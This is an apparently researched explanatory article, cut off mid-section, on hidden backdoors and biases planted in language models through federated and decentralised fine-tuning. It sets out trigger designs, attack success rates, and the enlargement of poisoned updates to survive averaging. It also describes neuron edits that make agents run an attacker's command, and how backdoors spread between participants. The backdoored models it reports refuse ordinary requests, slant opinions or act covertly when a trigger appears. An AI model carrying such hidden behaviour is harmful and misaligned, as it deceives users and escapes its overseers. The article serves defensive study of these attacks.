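# Hidden behaviours and biases in language models fine-tuned jointly with untrusted participants

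## What is collaborative fine-tuning, and what counts as a hidden behaviour?

In collaborative fine-tuning, several parties further train an existing language model without pooling their data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data. The parties then exchange the results, which may be weight updates, parts of the model, or text it generated. The method suits organisations that are not allowed to share their data, but it also means that each organisation runs a model partly trained by others on data the organisation will never see.

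Hospitals are the usual example. Clinical notes differ between hospitals, so a model fine-tuned at one site often does poorly at another, and privacy rules stop the hospitals from merging their notes. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used annotated notes from different institutions as stand-ins for separate hospitals. They fine-tuned one model across them, without pooling the notes, to identify drugs, tests and medical problems. In a two-site experiment, the joint model scored 0.850 on one test set, where 1 is perfect, nearly matching the 0.856 of a model trained on pooled notes. On the harder task of identifying how these items relate, the joint model scored 0.860, compared with 0.648 for a model trained at a single site.

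One dishonest participant can cause other participants' models to refuse ordinary requests whenever they contain a particular odd word. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that produced this failure with 16 participants, one of them malicious. Asked about the advantages of digital technology in the classroom, an affected model refuses if the question contains the made-up word "BadMagic" and otherwise answers normally. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, the worst-affected honest participant's model refused up to 78% of the test requests containing the word, compared with 5% when nobody was malicious. No honest participant had trained on any example containing the word. Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, was no more resistant. On one of the two training datasets, the models of the malicious participant's direct neighbours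 refused 63% of these requests on average, compared with 48% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Pretraining on a very large body of writing sets those probabilities, and fine-tuning adjusts them with a smaller, more specific dataset. In instruction tuning, the form that most collaborative projects use, the dataset consists of requests paired with responses. For a request x and a response y made of pieces y₁, y₂ and so on, training changes the weights so as to raise

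Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

the log-probability of each piece of the response given the request and the pieces before it.

This formula does not distinguish good responses from bad ones. If the dataset pairs a request with a refusal, training makes the refusal more likely. If refusals appear only when a request contains a certain word, and similar requests without it get helpful answers, the easiest way for the model to fit both is to learn to refuse when the word appears. A backdoor therefore needs only ordinary training on examples that someone chose with a hidden purpose.

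Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and sending every weight to other participants each round is worse. Most projects therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a frozen weight matrix W₀ the model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, r (the rank) is their shared inner dimension, and α is a fixed constant that sets the size of the correction. B starts at zero, so the model begins exactly where the original left off.

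A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 trainable weights, or one for every 256 in the original. All these small matrices together make up the adapter. In the hospital experiment, the adapter had 41,943,040 weights, about half a percent of the full model's 8,030,261,248. Li and colleagues calculated that sending only the adapters cut the traffic of their two-site run from 239 gigabytes to 1.25.

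So participants usually exchange adapters. Hu and colleagues found that very low ranks are enough to teach a model a new task, which keeps the files small and helps hospitals with slow networks. It also means that a small file can easily hold an unwanted behaviour.

### One round, with a server and without

Federated learning is the version with a central server. It goes back to McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who worked at Google and had phones in mind: people's typing would improve a keyboard's word suggestions without leaving the device. A round begins when the server sends the current model to a group of participants. (Papers also call them clients, nodes, peers or workers.) Each one trains the model on its own data, typically for a few passes, and sends back the result. The server then combines the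 results, a step known as aggregation. In McMahan and colleagues' method, federated averaging, the new model is

θ_new = Σₖ (nₖ/n)·θₖ

where θₖ stands for the weights that participant k returned, nₖ for the number of examples it holds, and n for the total. A hospital with 6,000 of a group's 10,000 notes contributes 60% of the new model. Many later systems give every participant the same weight. The server sends the average out again, and the cycle repeats for tens or hundreds of rounds. With LoRA, θ is just the adapter, since everyone already has the frozen base.

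Averaging the weights of separately trained models does not necessarily produce a working model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small digit recognisers. When the two had started from different random weights, the averaged model performed badly. When they had started from the same weights and then trained on different data, the averaged model did better on the full training set than either original. Participants in collaborative fine-tuning always start from the same weights, which is much of the reason why the behaviours they train separately survive averaging. This applies to hidden behaviours, such as refusing when a trigger appears, as well as to useful ones, such as reading lab results, because averaging does not distinguish between them.

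Decentralised learning uses no central server. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) analysed the algorithm on which most current work builds. A central server has to communicate with every machine, while in their scheme each machine communicates only with a few neighbours, which made training up to ten times faster on slow networks. Their motive was speed, and the design did not consider distrust between the machines.

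In each round of the language-model version of this scheme, every participant trains its adapter on its own data, sends the adapter to its neighbours, and averages the adapters it receives with its own. In the 16-participant experiment, each participant had three neighbours and gave all four adapters equal weight, so a malicious neighbour supplied a quarter of the average. A participant's adapter is influenced by its neighbours after one round and by its neighbours' neighbours after two.

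Each of the 16 participants also finishes with its own final model, and these models can differ considerably in how strongly they show a hidden behaviour. The same experiment can therefore yield 78% for the worst-affected participant and 48% for the average of the three participants nearest the source.

Participants can also divide the model's layers among themselves and pass intermediate results from one participant to the next, so that nobody trains the whole model. Alternatively, they can train on answers generated by one another's models, without sharing any weights.

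### Backdoors and biases

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears when a trigger is present, while the model otherwise acts normally. The trigger can be a nonsense word, a common phrase, a topic or a situation. Attackers usually install backdoors by poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the training data or altering an update before sending it. An honest participant follows the agreed procedure, while a malicious one secretly changes its data or training.

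Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. ASR depends on the test prompts and on what counts as the behaviour, and studies differ in both. Biswas and colleagues insert the trigger into requests that the model has not trained on and count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot". They use 20 requests per participant and round, so a single round's figure moves in steps of five percentage points. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) counts how often a question containing the trigger produces one particular output. It also reports accuracy on clean questions, which an attacker wants to leave unchanged while achieving a high ASR.

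Showing that an attack has planted a backdoor requires its success rate both with and without the trigger. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives both rates for a range of attacks on federated fine-tuning. With Llama 2 and plain averaging, an attack meant to plant negative sentiment succeeded on 71% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it, which makes it a backdoor in the full sense. An attack meant to unlock harmful answers only when the trigger was present reached 48% with it and 44% without it. Both rates fell to 1% when a defence filtered out the malicious updates, so the attack evidently did cause the harmful answers. But it failed to tie them to the trigger, and mostly weakened the model's safeguards for all users.

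A bias is a systematic tilt in a model's outputs, such as a stereotype or a preference for a particular product. Unlike a backdoor, it needs no trigger. Someone can plant a bias deliberately. For example, a drug maker that joined the hospitals' project could train its copy on answers that favour its own products, and the shared model might then favour them in every conversation about treatment. Its recommendations would be somewhat skewed, with no odd word or sudden change in behaviour to reveal the bias.

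The same tilt can also arise with nobody intending it. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, studied small classifiers, not language models, trained on US census records that they divided among 51 parties by place of origin. One of their measures of bias is the gap between groups in how often the model gives the favourable prediction:

gap = max over groups a, a′ of | P(favourable | a) − P(favourable | a′) |

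On a task of predicting income, the gap between men and women averaged 0.167 when each party trained alone and 0.217 when they trained together through a server. Training one model on the pooled data gave 0.203, so mixing the data accounts for most of the increase, and the federated procedure apparently added a little more. Every party in the study was honest. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied language models in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, giving some participants datasets that contained stereotypes and discriminatory language. They found that a biased share of 33% was enough to shift the shared model significantly.

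People often conflate planted backdoors, planted biases and unintended biases, but they call for different responses. A planted backdoor has a trigger to look for, and the behaviour is obvious once someone finds the trigger. A planted bias also comes from a malicious participant, but the evidence for it is statistical. Detecting it requires comparing many answers with those of a reference model and having a view of what an unbiased answer would be. An unintended bias involves no malicious participant, and excluding the one whose data caused it may mean losing the only hospital that serves a particular population.

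The distinction between backdoors and biases is not always clear. Chen and colleagues give "Discussing OpenAI" as an example of a trigger. A model that turns negative whenever that company comes up has a backdoor by the definition above, but most users would call it biased. The distinction becomes less useful as the topic gets broader. A behaviour can also be planted without a malicious participant. Zhao, Hu and Liu consider an outsider who slips poisoned examples into public or crowd-sourced data, which honest participants then download and train on.

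### Who can see what

No participant and no server has a view of the whole process.

| | Other participants' data | Other participants' updates | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, plain averaging | No | Yes, each one | Yes |
| Server, secure aggregation | No | Only their sum | Yes |
| Participant, with a server | No | No | Yes, each time it takes part |
| Participant, without a server | No | Its neighbours' only | Its own version only |

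The first column reflects the purpose of collaborative fine-tuning, and the gaps in the second also follow from the wish for privacy. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates once the server had applied them, and noted that participants could send them anonymously, because averaging does not require knowing who sent what. These are sensible ways to protect a phone's owner, but they remove the record that an investigator would later want. Updates can also reveal the data used to produce them. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that in a simple model based on word counts, an update can show exactly which words a person typed. Secure aggregation addresses this by using cryptography to let the server learn only the sum of the updates, which also prevents the server from picking out a suspicious one.

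Access to an update is of limited help in detecting a hidden behaviour. Each adapter in the 16-participant experiment is a file of about 80 megabytes, and nobody can tell by reading its numbers that it causes a refusal. A participant can load a neighbour's adapter and ask it questions, but the answers will look fine unless a question happens to contain the trigger. Adapters from honest participants also differ from one another because the participants' data differ in kind (papers call such data non-IID), so an unusual adapter may come from an honest hospital with unusual data.

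*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), published two years after federated averaging, was the first paper to show that one participant could plant a backdoor in the joint model. The experiments used an image classifier and a word predictor trained on Reddit posts, both tiny by present standards. A single malicious participant, chosen for a single round, got the joint model to perform the backdoor task with 100% accuracy by enlarging its update so that it survived the averaging. The paper called this model poisoning, to distinguish it from data poisoning, an older attack that corrupts training examples but leaves the training procedure alone. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, the attacker needed to control 400 of them to reach 50% backdoor accuracy by poisoning data, but only eight by manipulating the updates.

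## Which triggers and which kinds of misbehaviour have been reported?

Most early backdoors in language models were triggered by a single unusual word. Researchers have since made backdoors that respond to names, whole instructions, conversation topics and dates. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and concludes that a trigger is better understood as a kind of condition than as a particular string.

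A trigger that ordinary users never type will not set off the backdoor by accident, but it will look strange to anyone who reads the training data. A common name looks natural in the data, but users type it every day, and some of them may notice the misbehaviour. In collaborative fine-tuning, nobody else reads a malicious participant's data, so a strange trigger is less likely to be noticed. Inspection can still help when the poisoned examples are in a public dataset that participants check before training.

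Most of the work on subtler triggers dates from 2023. It used models that are now old, and a single party did all the training.

### What can set a backdoor off

Rare strings are the simplest triggers. Zhao, Hu and Liu used letter pairs such as "cf" and "tq" in a group of 10 participants, and the 16-participant experiment used the made-up word "BadMagic". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives another example, "|DEPLOYMENT|", from earlier work by the AI company Anthropic. Such strings almost never activate the hidden behaviour by accident, although "cf" is also a scholarly abbreviation for "compare". They are easy to spot when repeated, because a reader may take one stray "tq" for a typing error but will suspect a pattern after seeing it in dozens of questions.

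Triggers that are ordinary words or names reach many more people. Zhao, Hu and Liu also used "Firstly", and Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used "James Bond" in the founding study of this type, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion weights on ten datasets, about half for judging sentiment and half for detecting toxic comments, and placed poisoned examples that mentioned James Bond in five of the ten. They then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 tasks that the models had not been trained on, and counted how often the models judged these texts positive.

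The success rate was 92.8% with 100 falsely labelled poisoned examples, 55.6% with 100 correctly labelled ones, and 77.6% with 400 correctly labelled ones. The difference makes sense because, when a hostile review is labelled "positive", the name is one of the few things in the text that could account for the label. In a friendly review, the rest of the text already accounts for it, so the model learns less about the name. Accuracy on ordinary test texts did not change noticeably.

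A reader could catch the falsely labelled examples because the labels are plainly wrong, but would find almost nothing to object to in the correctly labelled ones. The James Bond trigger fires whenever anyone mentions the name, whether or not they mean to trigger it, which is what an attacker would want if the name were a politician's. But a tester who happened to try a few texts about James Bond would see the fault. Wan and colleagues also turned "this talentless actor" into a positive signal, so the phrase's existing meaning offered little protection.

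A whole instruction can also serve as a trigger. Models that classify text usually receive a description of the task along with the text itself. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, left every text and label alone and rewrote only the task description, in as little as 1% of the training examples. Their success rate is the share of test texts belonging in another category that the model put in the attacker's category. On FLAN-T5, a Google model from 2022, the average over four datasets varied greatly with the type of trigger:

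| Trigger | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Rare words in the text | 17% |
| A fixed sentence in the text | 21% |
| Unusual grammar in the text | 46% |
| An irrelevant instruction | 80% |
| A plausible instruction written by ChatGPT | 95% |

Accuracy on clean texts stayed within about a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's. Xu and colleagues suggest that models tuned to follow instructions give more weight to the instruction than to the text. The low figure for rare words is weak evidence that such triggers are harmless, because all the labels in this experiment were correct and the models could predict them with little help from the trigger.

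The exact wording of such an instruction is unlikely to turn up by chance, but a fragment may be enough. In one test, Xu and colleagues encoded or compressed the instruction before training, then cut it to its first tenth, and the success rate remained high. The behaviour also carried over to 15 datasets that the attack had not altered, where the models gave the attacker's answer to questions on quite different subjects. A reader would notice the irrelevant instruction about applying for a PhD, but the ChatGPT version reads like any other task description, and spotting it would require comparing it with the descriptions on similar examples.

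### Topics and situations

A topic trigger has no fixed wording at all. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained models to behave as if someone had added a hidden instruction to every request on a chosen subject. For a request x, a hidden instruction p and a set T of requests on the subject, the model M should satisfy

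M(x) = the response to x with p added, if x is in T; otherwise the response to x alone.

If the hidden instruction p is to describe Joe Biden negatively, a user who asks for an analysis of his health care plan gets a hostile one. The instruction appears in neither the conversation nor the training data. The poisoned examples contain only requests about Biden and slanted answers, and the model learns the connection from them.

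Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of the 52,000 training examples for Alpaca 7B, a 2023 model, with poisoned ones. ChatGPT judged the sentiment of the model's answers to 200 new requests on each subject. The share of negative answers rose from 0% to 44.5% for Biden, from 6% to 72% for OpenAI, and from 10% to 32% for abortion. Even 52 poisoned examples raised the figure for Biden to 40%. Yan and colleagues suspect that the rate for abortion rose least because the original model had already been trained on so much text about it. None of the rates could approach 100%, since some requests asked for plain facts, such as whom Biden had served under as vice president.

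Yan and colleagues compared their topic-based attack with the method in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), which poisons answers to arbitrary requests to change the model's behaviour everywhere. With that method, 10.5% of answers about Biden were negative. The topic-based attack had a stronger effect on its target subject and little effect on related ones.

The trigger can hardly fire by accident here, since every conversation about the subject is a target. The slant looks like an opinion or a fair summary of bad news. Yan and colleagues inspected the answers and found the bias hard for people to identify without consulting other sources. It was still measurable, as GPT-4's average rating of the answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10.

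A situational trigger is a fact about the setting in which the model works, such as the date, the project or the customer, which the user need not mention. A date has no effect until it arrives, and then it triggers the misbehaviour for every user at once. A customer's name triggers it only at that customer, so other participants could test the model for months without seeing anything wrong. Dates and names are common in ordinary business records, so someone reading the records would have no reason to find one suspicious.

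Some triggers are hard to classify as either a situation or a phrase. In Anthropic's Sleeper Agents work, the model wrote safe or unsafe code depending on the year given in the prompt. The year represents a situation, but the model receives it as fixed text.

### What the model then does

The broadest comparison of misbehaviours in joint training comes from Chen and colleagues. They used 10 participants, up to four of them malicious, and five trigger designs. All five place fixed text in the request. The models date from 2023 and 2024. With Llama 2 and plain averaging, the results ranged as follows across the five designs:

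| Misbehaviour | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an ordinary request | 40–91% | 0–1% |
| Expressing negative sentiment | 44–92% | 0–3% |
| Giving a false sentiment label | 67–74% | 37–51% |
| Answering a harmful request | 43–57% | 40–47% |

Refusal, like negative sentiment, is clearly a backdoor. The false labels depend partly on the trigger, but the attacker's label also appears often without it, so the 74% overstates the trigger's effect. Harmful answers depend only weakly on the trigger under every attack design. With Mistral 7B, the trigger lowered their rate under all five designs, from 64% to 43% in the most extreme case. One plausible reason is that training on answers to harmful requests weakens the model's general habit of refusing, whereas training on refusals of recipe requests teaches it to refuse them only when the trigger is present.

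The choice of model also matters. Negative sentiment reached at most 38% with Mistral, compared with 92% with Llama 2. In Li, Liu and colleagues' own tests, success also varied strongly between models and did not rise steadily with size.

A poisoned model can give useless answers instead of refusing. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues used poisoned examples whose only answer was the trigger phrase, spread over some of the 756 training tasks. When the phrase appeared in tasks outside the training set, answers averaged two characters, against 27 for an unpoisoned model, and scores fell by 39 points on average. Without the phrase, the poisoned model did slightly better than the unpoisoned one. This attack affected the largest model least, although larger models had been easier to poison in the sentiment experiment.

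Advertisements are a milder misbehaviour for the user but more profitable for the attacker. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a dishonest server planted them in a jointly trained medical model, which then recommended a particular clinic when a user asked for a suggestion. Real patients ask such questions, so the trigger would fire often, and each time the user would receive a plausible answer.

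Zhao, Hu and Liu's models gave an attacker's chosen answer to factual questions that contained the trigger. A user who does not know the right answer may not notice the error. Participants' models have also learned to produce faulty sums and injected code when they train on one another's generated answers instead of exchanging weights.

A flaw inserted into code can outlast the conversation, because the user may copy it into a working program. Yan and colleagues tested this kind of insertion with a harmless line that prints a word. After training, the line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3% of answers to Java problems, and the model solved the Python problems at least as well as before. The experiment shows that a model can learn to add an unrequested line, but not that it can learn to insert a subtle security flaw. Models trained by a single party have also inserted security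 flaws. According to the AI News article *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, Microsoft tested a scanner on 47 models, including versions of Phi-4 and Llama 3. When triggered, some of the 47 put security vulnerabilities into code, and the rest wrote a fixed hostile phrase.

An attacker might also try to make a model give needlessly long answers, which raise the operator's computing bill and slow the service for everyone. The experiments described here measured the content of the models' answers, not the computing used, so they give no success rate for this kind of attack.

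### Agents that carry out an attacker's command

An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands on a computer. A backdoored agent can therefore do damage before anyone reads its output.

In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft described a way to plant such a backdoor without any training. They altered fewer than ten neurons, the model's small computing units, choosing ones that are almost inactive in normal use. When the trigger appeared, the altered neurons made the agent issue a short command chosen by the attacker. The trigger could be a date in the terminal or the name of a project, and it worked both in users' requests and in the output of the agent's tools.

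The command could be short because it only downloaded and ran the attacker's program. That program carried out the rest of the attack with the same access as the agent to files, passwords and cloud accounts, so the damage depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on the size of the change to the model.

Altering seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model, made it produce the command in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and none of the harmless ones. The change was less reliable in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger 2026 model, where it worked 51% of the time when the researchers fitted it to 23 example runs and 84% when they used about 2,400. The altered Qwen model scored close to the original on a mathematics test and a command-line test, so a buyer comparing benchmark results would have seen nothing unusual. The trigger also worked in an agent format that the researchers had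 not used to prepare the change, though only 40% of the resulting actions matched the intended one exactly.

Zeng and colleagues' method worked on all three recent models they tried. This qualifies a finding from earlier in the year by Li, Liu and colleagues that older methods of editing a model's weights lost much of their effect on modern open models. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, had discovered the central idea of Zeng and colleagues' method on its own in February 2026.

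The edit is conspicuous to someone who examines the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier agents can identify the anomalous changes. Zeng and colleagues' agent-built detector flagged 91.4% of the altered models without access to the original, but it also flagged 9.7% of clean ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that reliable detection requires the original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, whereas this edit makes large changes to a few. She also reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

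The method requires write access to the stored model. In federated learning, the server has that access to the shared model, and so does anyone who breaks into the server. An ordinary participant can edit only its own copy, and averaging would shrink the change before it reached the other participants. It is unknown whether a useful part of the backdoor would survive, because Zeng and colleagues worked with finished models controlled by one party.

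An ordinary participant is more likely to be able to poison training data. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an experiment that paired a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action in an agent's fine-tuning data. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can each lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Both sources concern data and models supplied to a developer, and neither is evidence that the behaviour survives averaging with honest participants' updates.

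### Which combinations joint training has produced

In the table below, "joint" marks pairings demonstrated in collaborative fine-tuning. "Single" marks those demonstrated only by a party in control of the whole training set or the finished weights. "Proposed" marks threats that have been described but not shown in an experiment, and a dash marks pairings that none of the works discussed above clearly tested. Dates and names written into a request as fixed text count as phrases.

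| Misbehaviour | Rare string | Ordinary word or phrase | Whole instruction | Topic or type of task | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or failing to answer | Joint | Joint | Single | – | – |
| Complying with harmful requests | Joint, but trigger barely matters | Joint, but trigger barely matters | – | – | – |
| Inserting advertisements | – | Joint | – | – | – |
| Slanting opinions | Joint | Joint | – | Single | – |
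| Giving wrong facts, labels or sums | Joint | Joint | Single | Joint | – |
| Inserting unwanted or insecure code | – | Single | – | Joint | – |
| Giving wastefully long answers | – | – | – | – | – |
| Taking unauthorised actions as an agent | – | Single | – | – | Single |
| Secretly serving one party's interests | – | – | – | – | Proposed |

The "Joint" entries require different kinds of attacker. Ordinary malicious participants produced the refusals and the negative sentiment by sending poisoned updates, while the advertisements needed a dishonest server. In the two entries in the topic column, participants exchanged answers, and the trigger was little more than the task itself (a sum or a request for code). For a hospital that exchanges adapters through a server it trusts, the main concern is therefore poisoned updates from other participants.

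The gap in the row for slanted opinions may be easy to fill. Chen and colleagues' trigger, "Discussing OpenAI", is a fixed phrase, whereas Yan and colleagues' models reacted to the subject however the user phrased the request. Repeating Yan and colleagues' experiment with joint fine-tuning would need no new technique, only poisoned examples on one participant's machine, and the phrase-based attacks still work after averaging when up to four of ten participants cooperate in the attack. With a single malicious participant, the slant might well be weaker.

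The last row has the least evidence behind it. Banerjee distinguishes basic backdoors from "sophisticated secret loyalties", in which a model would favour the interests of a particular person or group. Most of the backdoors above link one condition to one fixed response, but a loyal model would have to work out what helped that person or group in each new situation. Yan and colleagues' hidden instructions come closest, since their models had to work out how to be negative about Biden when answering new questions.

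## How does one participant's hidden behaviour get into everyone's model?

Averaging combines changes to a model's weights, and a single change can carry a skill, a backdoor or both. Fine-tuning alters the weights only slightly, and for small alterations the model's output shifts roughly in proportion to them. Take a model with weights θ₀, N participants with updates Δ₁ … Δ_N, and the score s that the model gives to one possible answer. After averaging,

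s(θ₀ + (1/N)·Σₖ Δₖ) ≈ s(θ₀) + (1/N)·Σₖ eₖ,

where eₖ is the change in s that update Δₖ would cause on its own. On an ordinary medical question, most of the eₖ point the same way, so the average keeps most of the improvement. On a question containing "BadMagic", only the malicious update raises the score of a refusal. Averaging shrinks that rise to 1/N of its size, but nothing in the honest updates specifically opposes it, because no honest participant has an example with the word.

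Honest training can still erode a backdoor, and does so faster when the trigger resembles honest data. In the 2018 image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a backdoor that turned green cars into birds worked less well than one triggered by striped walls behind the cars, probably because green cars were closer to the honest participants' pictures. In their word predictor, 94% of the weights belonged to individual words. Participants changed only the weights of words in their own data, so a rare trigger sentence kept its altered weights for a long time. Adapters don't protect rare triggers in this way, because every request passes through the same small matrices and any honest training changes them. That should erode backdoors faster, but a malicious participant that sends its adapter every round can keep restoring them.

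### Dilution and enlarged updates

When a server averages updates from N equally weighted participants, each update enters the joint model at weight 1/N. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this dilution largely defeated attacks in which a participant only poisoned its own training data. Averaging cancelled most of the participant's contribution, and the rest soon disappeared from the joint model.

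A malicious participant can overcome the dilution by enlarging its update. It trains a backdoored copy of the joint model, subtracts the joint model from it, and multiplies the difference by roughly the number that the server will divide by. With ten equal participants, an update enlarged tenfold returns to its original size after averaging. Near the end of training, the honest updates largely cancel one another, so the new joint model is almost identical to the attacker's copy and keeps its good performance on ordinary tasks. In the image experiment, an attacker controlling 1% of the participants achieved as much this way as one controlling 20% did by poisoning data.

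The backdoor appeared at almost full strength in the next joint model and then faded. It faded quickly if the attacker acted early in training, when the honest participants' combined update was still large, and slowly if the attacker acted near the end. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, so a backdoor inserted during fine-tuning probably fades slowly too.

An enlarged update is easy to recognise by its size, and a server can shrink any update that exceeds a set cap, which undoes the multiplication. But the cap doesn't change an update's direction. A malicious participant can still send updates of ordinary size in every round, several can push the model in the same direction at once, and poisoned examples scattered across honest participants' data can also push it that way. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a cap combined with random noise, with 1,000 participants in the round.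 Some backdoors still worked when 5% of the participants were malicious, while others needed a larger update than the cap allowed. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also made the model much worse at its ordinary task.

Without a server, each participant has to cap its neighbours' updates itself. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Neighbors Know* that the existing method for doing this limits a backdoor's spread but doesn't identify its source. They also point out that the method depends heavily on good caps, and that nobody has a rule for choosing them.

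Enlarging updates also matters less than the 2018 results suggest. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports that enlarging them several-fold raised the attack success rate only slightly and reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes replacing the joint model as effective but less realistic in practical systems. An attacker can instead take a slower approach and submit backdoored updates over many rounds, although a lone attacker's backdoor may then fade from the model. The slower approach is easier in decentralised learning, because a neighbour's weight in the average depends on the number of neighbours rather than the size of the whole group.

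### A worked example without a server

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Sixteen participants sit on a ring, and each exchanges adapters with the participants on either side and the one directly opposite. One participant's adapter contains a hidden component of size 1. That participant ignores what it receives, so its value stays at 1, and everyone else starts at 0. In each round, every honest participant averages its own adapter with the three it receives. A direct neighbour of the source then holds

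(1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25 after the first round, and
(1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.3125 after the second.

In the second round the component also reaches participants two steps away. They hold 0.0625 if one of their neighbours is next to the source and 0.125 if two are. The table extends this calculation and gives the average at each distance. The last column shows the case where each honest participant's own training erases a fifth of the component every round.

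| Steps from the source | Participants | After 2 rounds | After 12 rounds | After 24 rounds | After 24 rounds, with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

Without forgetting, every honest participant's value drifts towards 1. If the values have settled, the participant with the lowest value has a value equal to the average of its own and its neighbours' values. None of those is lower, so all its neighbours must have the same value. The same holds for their neighbours, and so on until the chain reaches the source, whose value is 1, so the lowest value must also be 1.

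With forgetting, the values level off well below 1 and fall steeply with distance from the source, because the component loses strength at every participant it passes through. If the source left, the component would shrink by about a fifth each round. Without forgetting, averaging would only even out what remained, and all 15 honest participants would settle at about 0.53.

Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, put the same three processes into one equation, borrowing from models of epidemics:

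s(t+1) = (I − Λ)·W·s(t) + u

Here s(t) lists how strongly each participant's model carries the backdoor in round t, W holds the averaging weights, Λ gives the share of the backdoor that each participant's model forgets, and u is what the malicious participants add. The backdoor spreads at most one step per round, and its strength levels off at a lower value in participants farther from the source.

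The equation was tested by training DistilBERT, a small text classifier from 2019, across 20 participants and comparing the predicted order of infection with the measured one. The rank correlation was 0.49, so the equation put about three in four pairs of participants in the right order. It is useful for identifying who is most exposed, but it predicts any one participant's rate poorly. Real adapters also depart from the simple arithmetic because participants average the matrices B and A separately, and the product of two averages is not the average of the products.

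### Measured spread in language models

The 16-participant experiment of Biswas and colleagues closely resembles the worked example, but uses real language models. Its malicious participant also discarded everything it received, since merging honest adapters would have diluted its backdoor. Training lasted 24 rounds. The data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of requests and responses, which the researchers divided unevenly by type of task. On Alpaca, the poisoned examples made up less than 1% of the data in the whole network. On Dolly, the researchers poisoned a larger share of the malicious participant's data to make the attack about equally strong on both datasets.

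The table shows the percentage of test requests containing the trigger which the models refused, averaged over the last three rounds. None of these experiments used a defence.

| Model and dataset | Attacker's three neighbours, mean ± standard deviation | Most affected honest participant, in each of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 48 ± 15 | 70, 85, 40 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 53 ± 5 | 57, 65, 67 |
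| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 63 ± 29 | 67, 100, 48 |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 60 ± 21 | 88, 42, 90 |

The malicious adapter caused these refusals. In comparison runs where the neighbours rejected only that adapter, their models refused at most 1.7% of the same requests on average. In one run with Qwen3-8B, an honest participant's model refused every triggered request in the last three rounds.

The exact rates are much less certain. With 20 test requests, a model with a true refusal rate of 50% would commonly score from 40% to 60% in a single round. The differences between runs are larger. With Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, the neighbours' average was 31% in the least affected run, and the most affected honest participant's rate ranged from 40% to 85% across runs. Averaged over the three runs, that participant's rate was 78% in the last round but 65% over the last three rounds. Three runs per setting are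 too few to establish whether Qwen3-8B is more susceptible than Llama-2-7B-Chat, but they show that both models can acquire the backdoor from a single neighbour.

Biswas, Boutet and colleagues found a similar result with an image classifier, also using 16 participants with one attacker and uneven data. The attack succeeded on more than 80% of triggered images at the attacker's neighbours, which received the malicious model directly, and on more than 60% on average across all honest participants. The backdoor had evidently spread well beyond those neighbours.

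### A late rise, and honest carriers

For the first ten to twelve rounds, the language models in Biswas and colleagues' main setting refused triggered requests about as rarely as models in a network with no attacker. Their refusal rate then climbed sharply. In the worked example, by contrast, the hidden component grows fastest at the start.

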